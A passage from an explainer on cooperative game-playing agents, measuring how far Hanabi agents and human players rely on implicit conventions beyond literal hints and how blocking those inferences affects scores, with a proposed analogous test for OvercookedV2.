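Level 5 gets 75% of its total gap from cases where the partner names a card's colour and the agent immediately plays that card without knowing its number. The literal observer expects 41.1% of these plays to fail, but only 0.8% do. People do this about as well, with a gap of 40.9 points in this situation compared with the agent's 40.3.

People differ clearly from the agent when a hint touches one card and they respond by playing another. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. Such plays made up 2.64% of people's total and 0.28% of the agent's. In the clearest cases, 193 plays of a card that no hint had touched, the predicted failure rate was 69.6% and the actual rate was 5.7%. This fits the finesse, one of the H-Group conventions.

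A second collection of 1,858 games from the same site had the same pattern, with an overall gap of 27.62 points. But players there learn a published set of conventions, so neither collection represents people in general. Even pairs who appeared together only once, and whose players had at most two games in the data, had a gap of 22.1 points, probably because they already knew the conventions.

### Blocking one inference and blocking eight

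The gap can show where players depart from the literal reading, but it can't show how many points each inference is worth. To measure that, Fukushima and Puphal removed a level-5 agent's move whenever it was about to play a card in a chosen situation, so the agent took its next-best move instead. They did this for the eight situations that contributed most to the gap, one at a time and then all together, using the same decks each time.

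Blocking any common move disrupts a game, so the researchers also blocked random plays at the same rate. Blocking plays in the most important situation lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocking lowered it by 0.27. That leaves only 0.12 points for the lost inference, a difference that could be due to chance.

Blocking the eight situations separately lost a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight at once lost 1.84. The researchers estimate that about a point of the larger loss was ordinary disruption, though they extrapolated this from random blocks that were less frequent. The gap fell by a third, from 21.3 to 14.3.

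The agents lost little to single blocks because they found other ways to use the same information. When the program stopped them from responding immediately to a colour hint, many waited a turn and then played the card. The share of plays on cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the score fell by 2.03 points. When the program forbade them to play any card on colour hints alone, however long they waited, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to 3.5. These agents had no chance to retrain, and a team that could adapt would probably lose less.

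The same thing could mislead a tester in the kitchen. If clearing the broccoli off the wall hardly changes the score, the sender may still be revealing the recipe by where it stands. Before concluding that the receiver doesn't need the likely routes, the tester has to block them together and compare the result with random disruptions of the same frequency.

### A gap for the kitchen

A tester could do the same subtraction in OvercookedV2. With two equally likely recipes, a receiver that hasn't seen a lit display for the current order has a literal failure chance of 50%. If 10% of the soups it delivers in such cases are wrong, the gap is 40 percentage points. The tester has to leave out second attempts at an order, because a receiver that has already delivered the wrong soup can know the right one without any signal.

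In the Demo Cook kitchens, this number would be misleading, because a receiver that just plates whatever the sender has cooked would also have a large gap. The tester can instead use the swap test at moments when a finished soup is already waiting.
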